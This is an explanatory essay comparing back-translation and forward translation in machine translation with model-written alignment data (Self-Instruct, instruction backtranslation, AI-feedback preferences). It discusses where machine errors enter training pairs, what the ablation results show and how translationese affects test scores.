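# What the failures of back-translation in machine translation imply for alignment data that models write themselves

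## How back-translation works and how models write their own alignment data

Back-translation is a method of making training data for machine translation. To build a system that translates English into German, a developer takes German text that people wrote, has a second system translate it into English, and trains on the resulting pairs, with the machine's English as input and the human German as output. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) brought the idea from older statistical systems to neural ones, and within a few years it was the most common way to use text in a single language. Researchers have since measured how machine-written sentences affect the systems trained on them, and found some harmful effects.

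Developers of large language models now make much of their training data in a way related to back-translation. A language model first learns to continue text from the web and other sources. The developer then trains it on requests paired with good responses, and on judgements about which of two responses is better, in a phase called post-training. The examples that teach the model to be a helpful and safe assistant are its alignment data. People once wrote a large part of these examples, but models now write most of them. Whether the known failures of back-translation recur in this data depends a good deal on which part of each example the model wrote.

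### Learning from parallel data

An ordinary translation model learns from parallel data, meaning sentence pairs in which people wrote both halves. Call the source sentence $x$ and the target sentence $y$. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and gives every candidate translation a probability, which it builds up one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

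Training looks for parameters that make the human translations probable. Over a set $D$ of pairs, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The loss in this formula covers every token of $y$, so the model learns to write whatever $y$ contains, including mistakes. The tokens of $x$ appear only as a condition, so the loss doesn't train the model to write sentences like $x$, though a bad $x$ can still teach it a wrong association between input and output.

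Parallel data is scarce because somebody has to translate every sentence. Ordinary text in the target language is plentiful, since newspapers publish it daily. For English and German, Sennrich and colleagues had 4.2 million sentence pairs, compared with 160 million sentences of German news and 118 million of English. For Turkish to English, they had 320,000 pairs and 177 million English sentences.

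German text without English translations can help a system learn to translate into German, because the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, is a language model that also takes a source sentence into account. More German text gives it more practice at writing German. Sennrich and colleagues first tried the crudest version of this, pairing each German sentence with a single placeholder token where the English should be. This helped a little, but they couldn't add much of this data because a network trained on too many empty inputs stops relying on the source. They needed source sentences that at least resembled translations of the German, which a machine translation system could produce.

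### Back-translation step by step

The procedure has three steps.

1. Train a backward model $q_\phi(x\mid y)$ on the real pairs in $D$, with the sides swapped, so that it translates from the target language into the source language.
2. Take a large set $M_Y$ of real target-language sentences. For each $y$ in it, have the backward model generate a synthetic source $\hat{x}$.
3. Train the forward model $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the one the developer actually wants, on the real pairs and the synthetic pairs $(\hat{x},y)$ together.

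The combined objective adds one term to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{y\in M_Y}\log p_\theta(y\mid \hat{x}),\qquad \hat{x}\ \text{from}\ q_\phi(\cdot\mid y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is how often training uses a synthetic pair relative to a real one. The backward model stays frozen during the third step. Sennrich and colleagues shuffled the two kinds of pair together without labeling them for the network. Later researchers added tags to tell them apart.

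Step 2 doesn't specify how to generate a sentence from $q_\phi$. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each point and returns the best complete one. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, which yields more varied and sometimes stranger sentences. Sennrich and colleagues used beam search and took about a week to translate 3.6 million German sentences on one graphics processor. Three years later, *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) used 226 million German sentences alongside 5.18 million real pairs.

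That work also prints an example that shows what a synthetic pair looks like. The system under training translates English into German, so the German half is human:

- Target $y$, human: *Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde.*
- Source $\hat{x}$, by beam search: *These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate.*

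The English sentence reads well but mistranslates the German. In the German, the conflicting views underlie the political debate, among other things. The machine's English reverses this, so that the views rest on the debate. (The human English version has competing principles that "underlie" the debate.) But the error is in the input, and the model learns from this pair to produce a German writer's words.

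### BLEU and perplexity

Translation researchers mostly report quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how far an output overlaps with a human reference translation. For each length $n$ from one to four words, let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that the reference also contains. Then

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot B\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. On a 2015 news test, back-translation raised the English-to-German score of Sennrich and colleagues from 22.8 to 25.7 and the German-to-English score from 26.7 to 30.4. The placeholder trick had brought the first of these only to 23.2. Gains of about three points were large at the time and explain why the method spread. BLEU has an obvious weakness, though: a good phrase that the reference translator didn't happen to choose earns nothing. Bogoychev and Sennrich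 (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, warn that the score tracks quality only loosely, above all for strong systems, and they hired human raters for that reason.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big).$$

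A perplexity of 75 means that a language model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 75 equally likely tokens. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* reports a perplexity of about 75 for human-written source sentences under a simple language model trained on human text, and about 500 for synthetic source sentences that the backward model produced by sampling. Low perplexity means only that the text resembles the language model's training data, whether or not it is accurate.

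### Forward translation

Forward translation starts from the other side. The developer has a set $M_X$ of real sentences in the source language, trains an initial model $f(y\mid x)$ on the parallel data, and uses it to write a synthetic target $\hat{y}$ for each real source. The final model then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{x\in M_X}\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x),\qquad \hat{y}\ \text{from}\ f(\cdot\mid x).$$

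The only change is that the machine-written half of the pair is now the half that the loss covers. If the fairness example had been made this way, with a human English sentence and a machine's faulty German translation, the model would be learning to write the fault. Bogoychev and Sennrich make this point about errors and biases in general. They add that back-translation can be expected to make output more fluent because it gives the decoder more human prose to imitate, a reason that doesn't apply to forward translation.

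Why would anyone expect a model to improve by studying its own output? In one extreme case it can't. If $f$ is the same model that training starts from, and the targets are unfiltered random samples, the expected gradient at the outset is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_{\hat{y}}p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

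so on average the samples push the parameters nowhere. Any improvement has to come from something that breaks this symmetry. Beam search does, because it favours the likeliest outputs over typical ones. So does a filter that throws out bad outputs, or a different and stronger model in the role of $f$. With a stronger model the procedure is usually called distillation, and the two models the teacher and the student. Nearly all the alignment pipelines below rely on a filter or a teacher, and often both.

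### Fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

*ALMA* (2024), a proposal for aligning models with very few human annotations, divides alignment data into prompts, responses and judgements. A person or a machine can produce each of these three parts, whereas a translation pair has only two.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the first two. It trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts, using the same loss as translation, except that $x$ is now a prompt, $y$ is a response, and the model is conventionally written $\pi_\theta$ instead of $p_\theta$. The sum usually runs over only the response's tokens, so the asymmetry carries over from translation, and the model learns to write responses to prompts but not the prompts themselves.

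A judgement turns two responses into a preference pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the response labelled better and $y_l$ the one labelled worse. There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The older one first fits a reward model, a network $r(x,y)$ that gives a response a numerical score, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better response outscores the worse one. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write fresh responses and makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The other way, direct preference optimization or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, train their models this way. DPO scores a response by how far training has raised its probability:

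$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from it. The loss for one pair is the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r$, so it falls as training raises the log-probability of the better response more than that of the worse one.

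Judgements supplied by a model are called AI feedback. Banerjee and colleagues built an AI feedback pipeline in which people write only the instructions to the models. A language model with 8 billion parameters plays a user, following one of many short character descriptions that keep the requests varied. The same model writes two candidate replies to the final request. A larger model then compares the replies 32 times, with their order shuffled to cancel any bias toward the one shown first, and the majority choice becomes the label.

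Model-written alignment data is attractive mostly because it is cheap. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human preference example at about \$1.30, an estimate based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and that of a synthetic one at one to two cents. Up to \$1,000, the highest budget at which they trained on both, synthetic data for general helpfulness did as well as human data or better. They measured this by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a fixed rival's. The judge was a language model and the models they trained were small, so the result is weak evidence about the best that human data could do at a large laboratory. It does show why a developer with a limited budget would start with synthetic data.

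### Who writes what

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) set an early pattern for model-written instruction data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, then repeatedly showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, eight tasks from a growing pool (six written by people and two by the model) and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then supplied inputs and outputs for each task. Simple rules removed malformed examples and instructions too similar to existing ones, which left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, giving the prompt's tokens zero weight in the loss.

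When asked for inputs to a classification task, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all belonged to the same class. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it wrote mostly correct sentences. So for classification tasks, which made up about a fifth of the instructions, the method had the model list the possible answers first and then write an input to fit each one. Back-translation also works in this order, from output to input, but here the model also writes the answer it starts from.

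Instruction backtranslation takes its name and its order of steps from back-translation in machine translation. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) start with passages that people wrote on the web and have a model write the instruction each passage would answer.

| Method | Who writes the prompt or source | Who writes the response or target | Who writes the label | Closest translation method |
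|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Machine | Person | No label | – |
| Forward translation | Person | Machine | No label | – |
| Self-Instruct | Model, starting from 175 human tasks | Model | No label; fixed rules filter the examples | Forward translation, with a synthetic source as well |
| Instruction backtranslation | Model | Person | Model, as a quality score for filtering | Back-translation |
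| Preference data labelled by a model | Person or model | Model, for both responses | Model | Forward translation, plus a synthetic label |

The response column matters most because it holds the text that the model learns to write. A person wrote the response in only one of the three alignment methods. In the other two, the response is machine-written, like the target text in forward translation, and in Self-Instruct the input is machine-written too. Back-translation is therefore the wrong first comparison for most self-generated alignment data. The label in the last row has no counterpart in a translation pair.

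### How much of the data is synthetic

Some developers' post-training reports show how common the forward pattern has become. NVIDIA reported in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that its pipeline synthesised over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and that humans annotated about 20,000 examples. But Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, from the same year, used millions of human annotations, according to *ALMA*.

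NVIDIA has continued the practice with its more recent models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes fine-tuning data consisting "mostly of synthetic data". Three models from other developers wrote parts of it: Kimi K3 wrote the worked solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro the mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 the competitive programming data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA gathered about 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 carries out command-line tasks, some of which it had also invented. In another part of that dataset, models also simulate the user and the software environment.

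The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data, provides the most detailed accounting. The fine-tuning set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 2,268,468 examples. WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, three collections of prompts from people, supply 188,451 of them, about 8%. Much of the rest is mathematics and code, where a single problem can appear up to sixteen times with different solutions. Models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote all the responses. When a person wrote the prompt, this is forward translation in the strict sense, because the input is human and the output comes from a machine, with a teacher model as $f$.

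That dataset relies heavily on filters. The laboratory ran test cases on the programs in its Python set, used rule-based checks to see whether responses followed precise instructions, and discarded failures. Its reinforcement learning stage similarly compares mathematical answers with known solutions. Neither translation nor open-ended conversation has an equivalent pass-or-fail test. For conversation, a language model instead scores each response between 0 and 1.

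The preference data for the same model does not even use a judge. It consists of 200,000 prompts, each with one response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's response always counts as the better one.

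## Errors in the machine-written half of a pair

In back-translation, a machine's mistakes stay in the input, whereas in forward translation they are in the output that the model learns to write. If this difference is large, it matters a good deal for alignment data, where models write most of the responses.

### What a perfect student would learn

The argument becomes exact for an idealised model that fits its synthetic data perfectly. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For forward translation, with generator $f$, that means

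$$p^*(y\mid x)=f(y\mid x),$$

so the ideal student is a copy of its generator, faults included. For back-translation, with backward model $q_\phi$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p^*(y\mid \hat{x})=\frac{p(y)\,q_\phi(\hat{x}\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,q_\phi(\hat{x}\mid y')},$$

where $p(y)$ is how often sentence $y$ occurs in the human text. The backward model's errors enter only through $q_\phi$, which governs which human sentence goes with which input. A bad backward model can attach the wrong German sentence to an English one, but it can't make the ideal student write German that nobody wrote. In the worst case the synthetic source has nothing to do with $y$. Then $q_\phi$ cancels and leaves $p(y)$, a model that writes good German about something else.

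Real networks generalise, and they train on real pairs too, so this is only a guide to what to expect, but it fits what human raters noticed. Bogoychev and Sennrich had four English speakers rate French-to-English output from 1 to 5. On sentences first written in French, back-translation raised the fluency rating from 3.87 to 4.05 and forward translation lowered it to 3.60. Ratings for how much of the meaning survived hardly differed (4.18 for the baseline, 4.15 for back-translation and 4.10 for forward translation).

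Freezing parts of the network gives more direct evidence. In *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, Burlot and Yvon (2019) continued training an English-to-French system on text from the European Parliament. With back-translated pairs, it reached 33.3 BLEU, and 33.2 when they froze the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source. With human-written sources, the same freeze lowered the score from 35.1 to 34.0. With forward-translated pairs, freezing the decoder instead barely changed the score (31.9 to 31.8). So the network seems to learn mainly from whichever half people wrote.

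### How much a better generator helps

If output errors do more harm than input errors, improving the generator should help forward translation more than back-translation. Bogoychev and Sennrich tested this on Finnish-to-English, with 3.1 million real pairs and 14.5 million sentences for each kind of synthetic data, and on Estonian-to-English, with 0.9 million real pairs and 2.9 million synthetic sentences of each kind. They made each synthetic set twice, once with a weaker generator and once with a stronger one, and trained the same kind of final system on each version. In the table below, the final scores are averages over the test sets, and the last column is the final system's gain divided by the generator's gain.

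| Language and method | Generator's BLEU | Final system's BLEU | Final system with no synthetic data | Gain per generator point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, back-translation | 17 → 26 | 23.7 → 24.8 | 21.9 | 0.12 |
| Finnish, forward translation | 17 → 23 | 19.7 → 21.7 | 21.9 | 0.33 |
| Estonian, back-translation | 12 → 18 | 20.3 → 25.0 | 19.6 | 0.78 |
| Estonian, forward translation | 15 → 17 | 17.5 → 20.7 | 19.6 | 1.6 |

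Per BLEU point of generator quality, forward translation was nearly three times as sensitive as back-translation in Finnish and about twice as sensitive in Estonian. It was more sensitive in both languages whether or not the test sentences were originally in English. But the ratios are unreliable, because each rests on two generators and because BLEU points aren't quite comparable between the back-translation generators, which write Finnish or Estonian, and the forward ones, which write English. The scores are also rounded, so an Estonian forward generator that went from "15 to 17" may have improved by anything from one point to three, which would put the last figure between 1.1 and 3.2.

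The comparison with systems trained without synthetic data is more reliable. Data from the weak forward generator made both final systems about two points worse than using no synthetic data. With data from the strong one, the Finnish system only matched its score without synthetic data. Back-translation helped in all four cases, even with an Estonian generator that scored 12.

Input errors still do harm, however. Estonian back-translation was more than twice as sensitive to the quality of its generator as Finnish forward translation was. When the generator is poor enough, the synthetic source often has little to do with the target, and the student learns associations that are close to random. But with 35.8 million real French–English pairs, a back-translation generator about 3 points worse gave a final system about a third of a point better. The generator's quality had stopped mattering in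 that case, at least over a gap that small.

Burlot and Yvon's figures agree with the Finnish ones. Their worst backward system, a pre-neural statistical model that they trained on only 50,000 pairs, scored about 12 points below their best. Swapping the worst for the best raised the final English-to-French system from 31.6 to 33.3, or 0.14 per generator point, and the English-to-German system by 0.10 per point. They also ran a comparison with the generators nearly level, at about 31 BLEU each for French. Back-translation then gained about 2 points over the baseline and forward translation 0.7. (Part of that difference has another cause: the forward generator was the baseline system itself, which had little to teach its own successor.)

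An input can be very strange and still be useful, as long as it carries some information about the output. Burlot and Yvon used the German target as its own source, marking every word as foreign, deleting some words and slightly shuffling the rest. The system scored 22.9, against 23.0 with proper back-translation and 21.4 with neither kind of data. When they replaced every source word with a dummy token, the French system fell slightly below its baseline and lost 1.6 points on news. Human-written sources remained better than any of these, by 1.8 points over back-translation in French and 3.7 in German.

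### Regular errors and random ones

Both of these studies vary the overall quality of a generator. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, varied the kind of error instead. They added artificial noise to a clean German-to-English corpus, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data, and placed several kinds on either side of the pair. The system scored 27.2 BLEU without noise. These are the changes when the noise equalled the clean data in size:

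| Kind of noise | On the source side | On the target side |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated copy of the other half | −0.3 | −24.0 |
| Text in a third language (French) | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Words in random order | −1.7 | −1.1 |

Copying the German source sentence to the target side does far more damage than any other error, because it teaches the system to output German instead of translating it. Copies amounting to only 5% of the clean data cut the score from 27.2 to 17.6. At 20%, the system returned 60% of test sentences unchanged. Copying on the source side is nearly harmless, as expected from the asymmetry.

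Random word order is a counterexample, since it hurts slightly more in the source. A network probably learns an error from its targets only if the error follows a rule. Copying the input is a very simple rule, but a random shuffle follows none, so the network can't learn to reproduce it. The French targets are an intermediate case. They made up as much as half of the target text, yet only 6.7% of the output was in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the French data covering different topics from the test, which let the system learn when to produce French.

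They also shuffled the sentences on one side of the corpus, so that both halves of a pair were good text but unrelated. Random mismatches mostly cancel out, so an equal amount of this noise lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

Errors in model-written responses are worrying because they are likely to be regular. When one network writes a hundred thousand responses, the same tendencies produce its errors each time, and a student model trained on the responses can learn them.

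### The instruction backtranslation pipeline

One way to avoid the problem would be to use outputs written by people, as back-translation does in machine translation. Li and colleagues tried this when they built their dataset with instruction backtranslation.

1. Take 3,200 pairs of prompts and responses that people wrote, from the OpenAssistant collection. Use only English responses from the first turn of a conversation, and only those that annotators ranked highest.
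2. Cut 502,133 passages out of web pages. Each is the text under a heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long. Simple rules drop repetitive passages and headings such as "advertisement".
3. Fine-tune a base model (LLaMA, from Meta) on the 3,200 pairs with their sides swapped, so that it predicts a prompt from a response. Have it write an instruction for every passage.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the base model on the same pairs in the normal direction. Prompt it to rate every new pair on a 5-point scale.
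5. Train a better model on the top-rated pairs plus the original 3,200, have that model rate all the candidates again, and train the final model on the new selection.

The final selection kept the 41,821 pairs that scored at least 4.5, about 8% of the candidates. A cut-off of 4 would have kept 195,043.

Steps 1 to 3 are back-translation with prompts and responses in place of languages. Steps 4 and 5 have no counterpart in the translation recipe, which uses all of the backward model's output. To test whether these two steps were necessary, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing amounts of data. Adding unrated pairs did not improve the win rate, and sometimes made the model worse when the 3,200 seed pairs were left out. The win rate kept rising as they added top-rated pairs. The full method, which also tagged each example with its origin, produced a 65-billion-parameter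 model that won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LIMA, a model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%.

The model's ratings helped even though they were not very accurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 candidates by hand and judged 20% of them to be high quality. In the first round, 44% of the model's picks were high quality, and it picked only 9% of all the high-quality candidates. In the second round those figures were 52% and 44%, and for GPT-4 they were 88% and 92%. Nearly half of what the pipeline selected was therefore probably still poor by the researcher's standard.

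### A web page is not an answer by construction

People had written every response in the unrated data. By the argument from translation, the model should have gained from it. Why didn't it?

Translation is close to symmetric. If an English sentence accurately translates a German one, then the German sentence accurately translates the English. Any well-formed German sentence, including a human-written target, is therefore the right output for some English input, and the pair is wrong only if the machine has not produced that input.

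Answering isn't symmetric, because a passage can concern a question, and even contain the facts that settle it, without being a good reply. Its author wrote it for other readers and another purpose, perhaps to sell something or fill a blog. In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, the backward model took a web page from a business that coaches people with disabilities in sport and wrote a request from the business's owner, who asks what to include in handouts for parents. The "response" is the page's sales text, which describes the programme and recommends 8 or 12 sessions. Both halves are fluent, and the prompt is a sensible guess, but a model trained on the pair learns to answer a request for advice with sales text.

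In the formula for back-translation, the student inherits $p(y)$, the distribution of the human text. This suits a translator, which should write German roughly as Germans do (differences in subject matter aside). For an assistant, $p(y)$ is the distribution of web pages, and an assistant's answers shouldn't read like typical web pages. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume only that some web text would serve as good answers, and the rating step is meant to find it.

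They blame both the uneven quality of web text and mistakes in the generated instructions, but their ablation can't separate the two because the rating step removes both at once.

### Rewriting the human text

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, came closer to separating them by changing only the response. They generated instructions in the same way for documents from Dolma, an open collection of web text, and rated the pairs. Then they gave Llama-2-70B-chat each instruction and its original document, and told it to improve the document as a response, copying where possible and trying not to add facts. For comparison, they had the same model answer some of the instructions without seeing the document, which is plain distillation.

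The table gives win rates for 70-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning on each dataset. In the first column of results, GPT-4 judges each model's answers against those of text-davinci-003. The other two columns compare the models with GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger baseline, and correct for answer length.

| Response in the training data | Examples | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, length-controlled | Claude 3 Opus as judge, length-controlled |
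|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered | 51,200 | 87.42% | 16.71% | 17.66% |
| Web text, rewritten without filtering | 51,200 | 90.52% | 17.44% | 21.54% |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.74% | 16.68% | 19.09% |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.22% | 17.90% | 17.55% |
| Model's own answer to filtered prompts | 25,600 | 87.58% | 17.80% | 17.50% |

On the original measure, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriting responses without filtering the pairs beat filtering alone by three points, although only 13.6% of their candidate pairs earned the top rating. Combining the two gained another 1.2 points. This suggests that most of the problems were in the responses. A user might still ask something as clumsy as a generated instruction, so the pair is sound once the response answers it. Alignment data thus tolerates bad inputs, as back-translation does.

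The evidence is weaker than the first column suggests. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a correction for length, the differences between filtering and rewriting shrink to less than a point, and filtering plus rewriting is level with filtering alone. Claude 3 Opus still rated the models trained on rewritten text higher, but all the judges are language models and may favor text that a language model has polished. Rewriting's 2.6-point advantage over distillation on the original measure disappears under both of the newer ones.

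A win rate may miss the main benefit of giving the rewriter the source document, which is accuracy. When asked about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe, the distilling model gave the year as 1971 and described recordings to match. According to the web page, the tour was in November 1990 and the recordings were two different ones, and the rewritten answer kept those details. But a rewriter can also invent details. It expanded a one-sentence Apple announcement into a full press release with made-up quotations from two chief executives.

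### Newer models

Li and Nguyen's experiments used models from 2023. Later tests point the same way, and more strongly.

In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same web documents, with Llama 3 70B as the generator, 100,000 examples each and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. In their own method, a model writes every response, either by carrying out a request to rework the document or by answering an instruction it inferred from the document and then revising that answer with the document at hand. Plain instruction backtranslation, which uses human-written text as the responses, averaged 13.65 over their instruction-following tests, while their method averaged 28.17. On IFEval, where a program rather than a model checks whether responses obey precise instructions, the student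 succeeded on 26.9% of prompts with backtranslation and 41.4% with their method. The result for Magpie, a dataset with no web text, is perhaps more telling. Llama 3 wrote both its prompts and its responses, and it averaged 24.15, well above the data with human-written responses.

The human text contributed something. When GPT-4o-mini was the writer, leaving out the revision step lowered the average instruction-following score from 28.4 to 27.9 and the score on a general-knowledge test from 61.2 to 59.8. These losses are modest compared with the gain from having a model write the response.

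*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that training on web documents paired with generated instructions made a model worse. The study covered the humanities and social sciences and used Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, which averaged 50.73 across the benchmarks before any fine-tuning. After training on the pairs, its average fell to 37.57, even though the documents had passed several quality filters and a model had tidied their wording. Its general-knowledge score barely changed (77.1 to 76.9), but its instruction-following score fell from 31.2 to 10.9, so the training had preserved its knowledge but taught it a bad way of responding. The average rose to 57.84 when a model, given the document, wrote the answers instead and a check removed instructions that didn't fit their documents. Peng and colleagues conclude that the documents are unsuitable as answers. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025)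 also reports beating instruction backtranslation, with a method that needs no human seed pairs.

Human writing may be worth more in the prompt than in the response. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) pairs real users' requests with model-written responses, and reports better results than with model-written requests. Nguyen and colleagues found the same when they had one model answer prompts from several sources. A student model trained on prompts that people had typed to ChatGPT did better than one trained on backtranslated prompts, even after the researchers matched the two sets for length. Pairing human prompts with model responses corresponds to forward translation, which did worse than back-translation in most of the translation experiments.

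The models trained in these tests were all far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, but it would be surprising if the result reversed for the larger ones. Web pages have not become better answers since 2023, while the models that could write the answers have improved greatly. Back-translation worked so well partly because people then wrote much better German than machines did.

The warning about output errors applies in part to alignment data. Results still depend on who writes the output. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the rewriting to a 7-billion-parameter chat model, or to a 70-billion-parameter one that had only the 3,200 seed examples to work from, the students' win rates fell. But the translators' remedy of using human-written text as the output does not carry over. Li and colleagues gained nothing from adding unrated web passages, and Peng and colleagues' student got worse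 even though its target documents had passed quality filters. Developers therefore have to check the responses whether a model or a person wrote them.

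## Translationese and its effect on translation systems

Machine-written text can differ from human text even when it contains no mistakes. Translations, even those by professional translators, have a recognisable style that linguists call translationese. Back-translation fills the input side of the training data with translationese. Around 2020, researchers disagreed about whether training on such text makes a system worse at translating ordinary text or only lowers its test scores.

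### Features of translated text

Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, list four features of translationese. Simplification means that a translation uses fewer distinct words and plainer constructions than native text, for instance because the translator translates several synonyms with the same word. Normalisation means that it favours standard phrasing. Explicitation means that it spells out what the original left implied. Interference means that the source language affects its word order and word choice.

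*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives an example of interference. A typical German translation of the English headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" is *Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben*. A linguist asked to reword this translation as much as possible wrote *Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen* ("the problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent"). Both are correct German, but only the typical translation follows the English clause by clause.

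Machines do the same with single phrases. For "tax free", a system that Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, trained in the ordinary way wrote *libre d'impôt*, a literal rendering that French documents rarely use. A version that they steered towards native French wrote *pas imposable*, "not taxable". They also measured the style with two ratios, both of which tend to be lower in translated text:

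$$\text{lexical variety}=\frac{\text{distinct words}}{\text{all words}},\qquad \text{lexical density}=\frac{\text{nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs}}{\text{all words}}$$

These measures are crude. When Riley and colleagues switched a single model from a translated style to a native one, lexical variety rose only from 0.255 to 0.260. Other features vary by language. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) found that news translated from English into other languages mostly had longer sentences than news written in those languages, although linguists often describe translated sentences as shorter than native ones.

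The evidence on how closely machine output resembles human translation is mixed. Burlot and Yvon found that machine translations were simpler than human ones and followed the source's word order more closely. Riley and colleagues trained a classifier to tell native news from machine translations, then tested it on native text and human translations. It could still tell them apart, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.81 for French and 0.85 for German. But it had probably learned partly from subject matter, since newspapers in different countries cover different events. To remove that clue, they trained another classifier on native sentences and the same sentences after one system had translated them into another language and a second had translated them back. It scored 0.68 and 0.65, about what a classifier could get by giving every sentence the same label. Either the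 style of translated text is hard to detect in a single sentence, or translating a sentence there and back produces something less like human translation than translating it once does.

The resemblance has weakened but not disappeared. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes large language models as more fluent and less literal translators than earlier systems, but notes that even good machine translation is detectably different from native text. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) lists unnatural expressions among the main problems with translation by language models.

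### Original and reverse test sentences

Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT, which runs a yearly competition in translating news. For its Chinese–English test in 2017, the organisers took 1,000 sentences from Chinese news with human translations into English, and 1,001 sentences from English news with human translations into Chinese. The resulting 2,001 pairs could test systems in both directions, which halved the cost. From 2014 to 2018 all WMT test sets had this half-and-half design, so a system translating in either direction faced two kinds of sentence:

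| Portion of the test set | Source that the system receives | Reference that BLEU compares with |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Natural text | Human translation |
| Reverse | Human translation | Natural text |

Users mostly want translations of natural text, which only the original portion tests.

The design became controversial in 2018, when researchers at Microsoft announced that their Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators on the 2017 test. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that the reverse portion had skewed the comparison in the machine's favour. Graham and colleagues later separated Microsoft's own ratings by portion. On a scale from 0 to 100, human translations of original sentences averaged 67.1 and those of the best system 64.8. On reverse sentences, human translations averaged 70.0 and the best system's 73.8. These averages cover only 92 original sentences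 and 89 reverse ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) found a similar pattern with other raters, who significantly preferred the human translation when the source was original Chinese but not when it was Chinese translated from English.

The same inflation occurs across languages. Zhang and Toral looked at the best system in each of 17 translation directions from 2016 to 2018. Human raters scored the reverse portion higher in every case, by about 25 points for English to Turkish in 2017 but only a tenth of a point for Russian to English in 2018. The effect was smaller for better systems, and the similarity of the two languages made no clear difference. Graham and colleagues looked at all the systems from 2017 and 2018 and found that almost all scored higher on reverse sentences. The average gap ranged from 1.65 points for Russian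 to English to 18.04 for English to Latvian.

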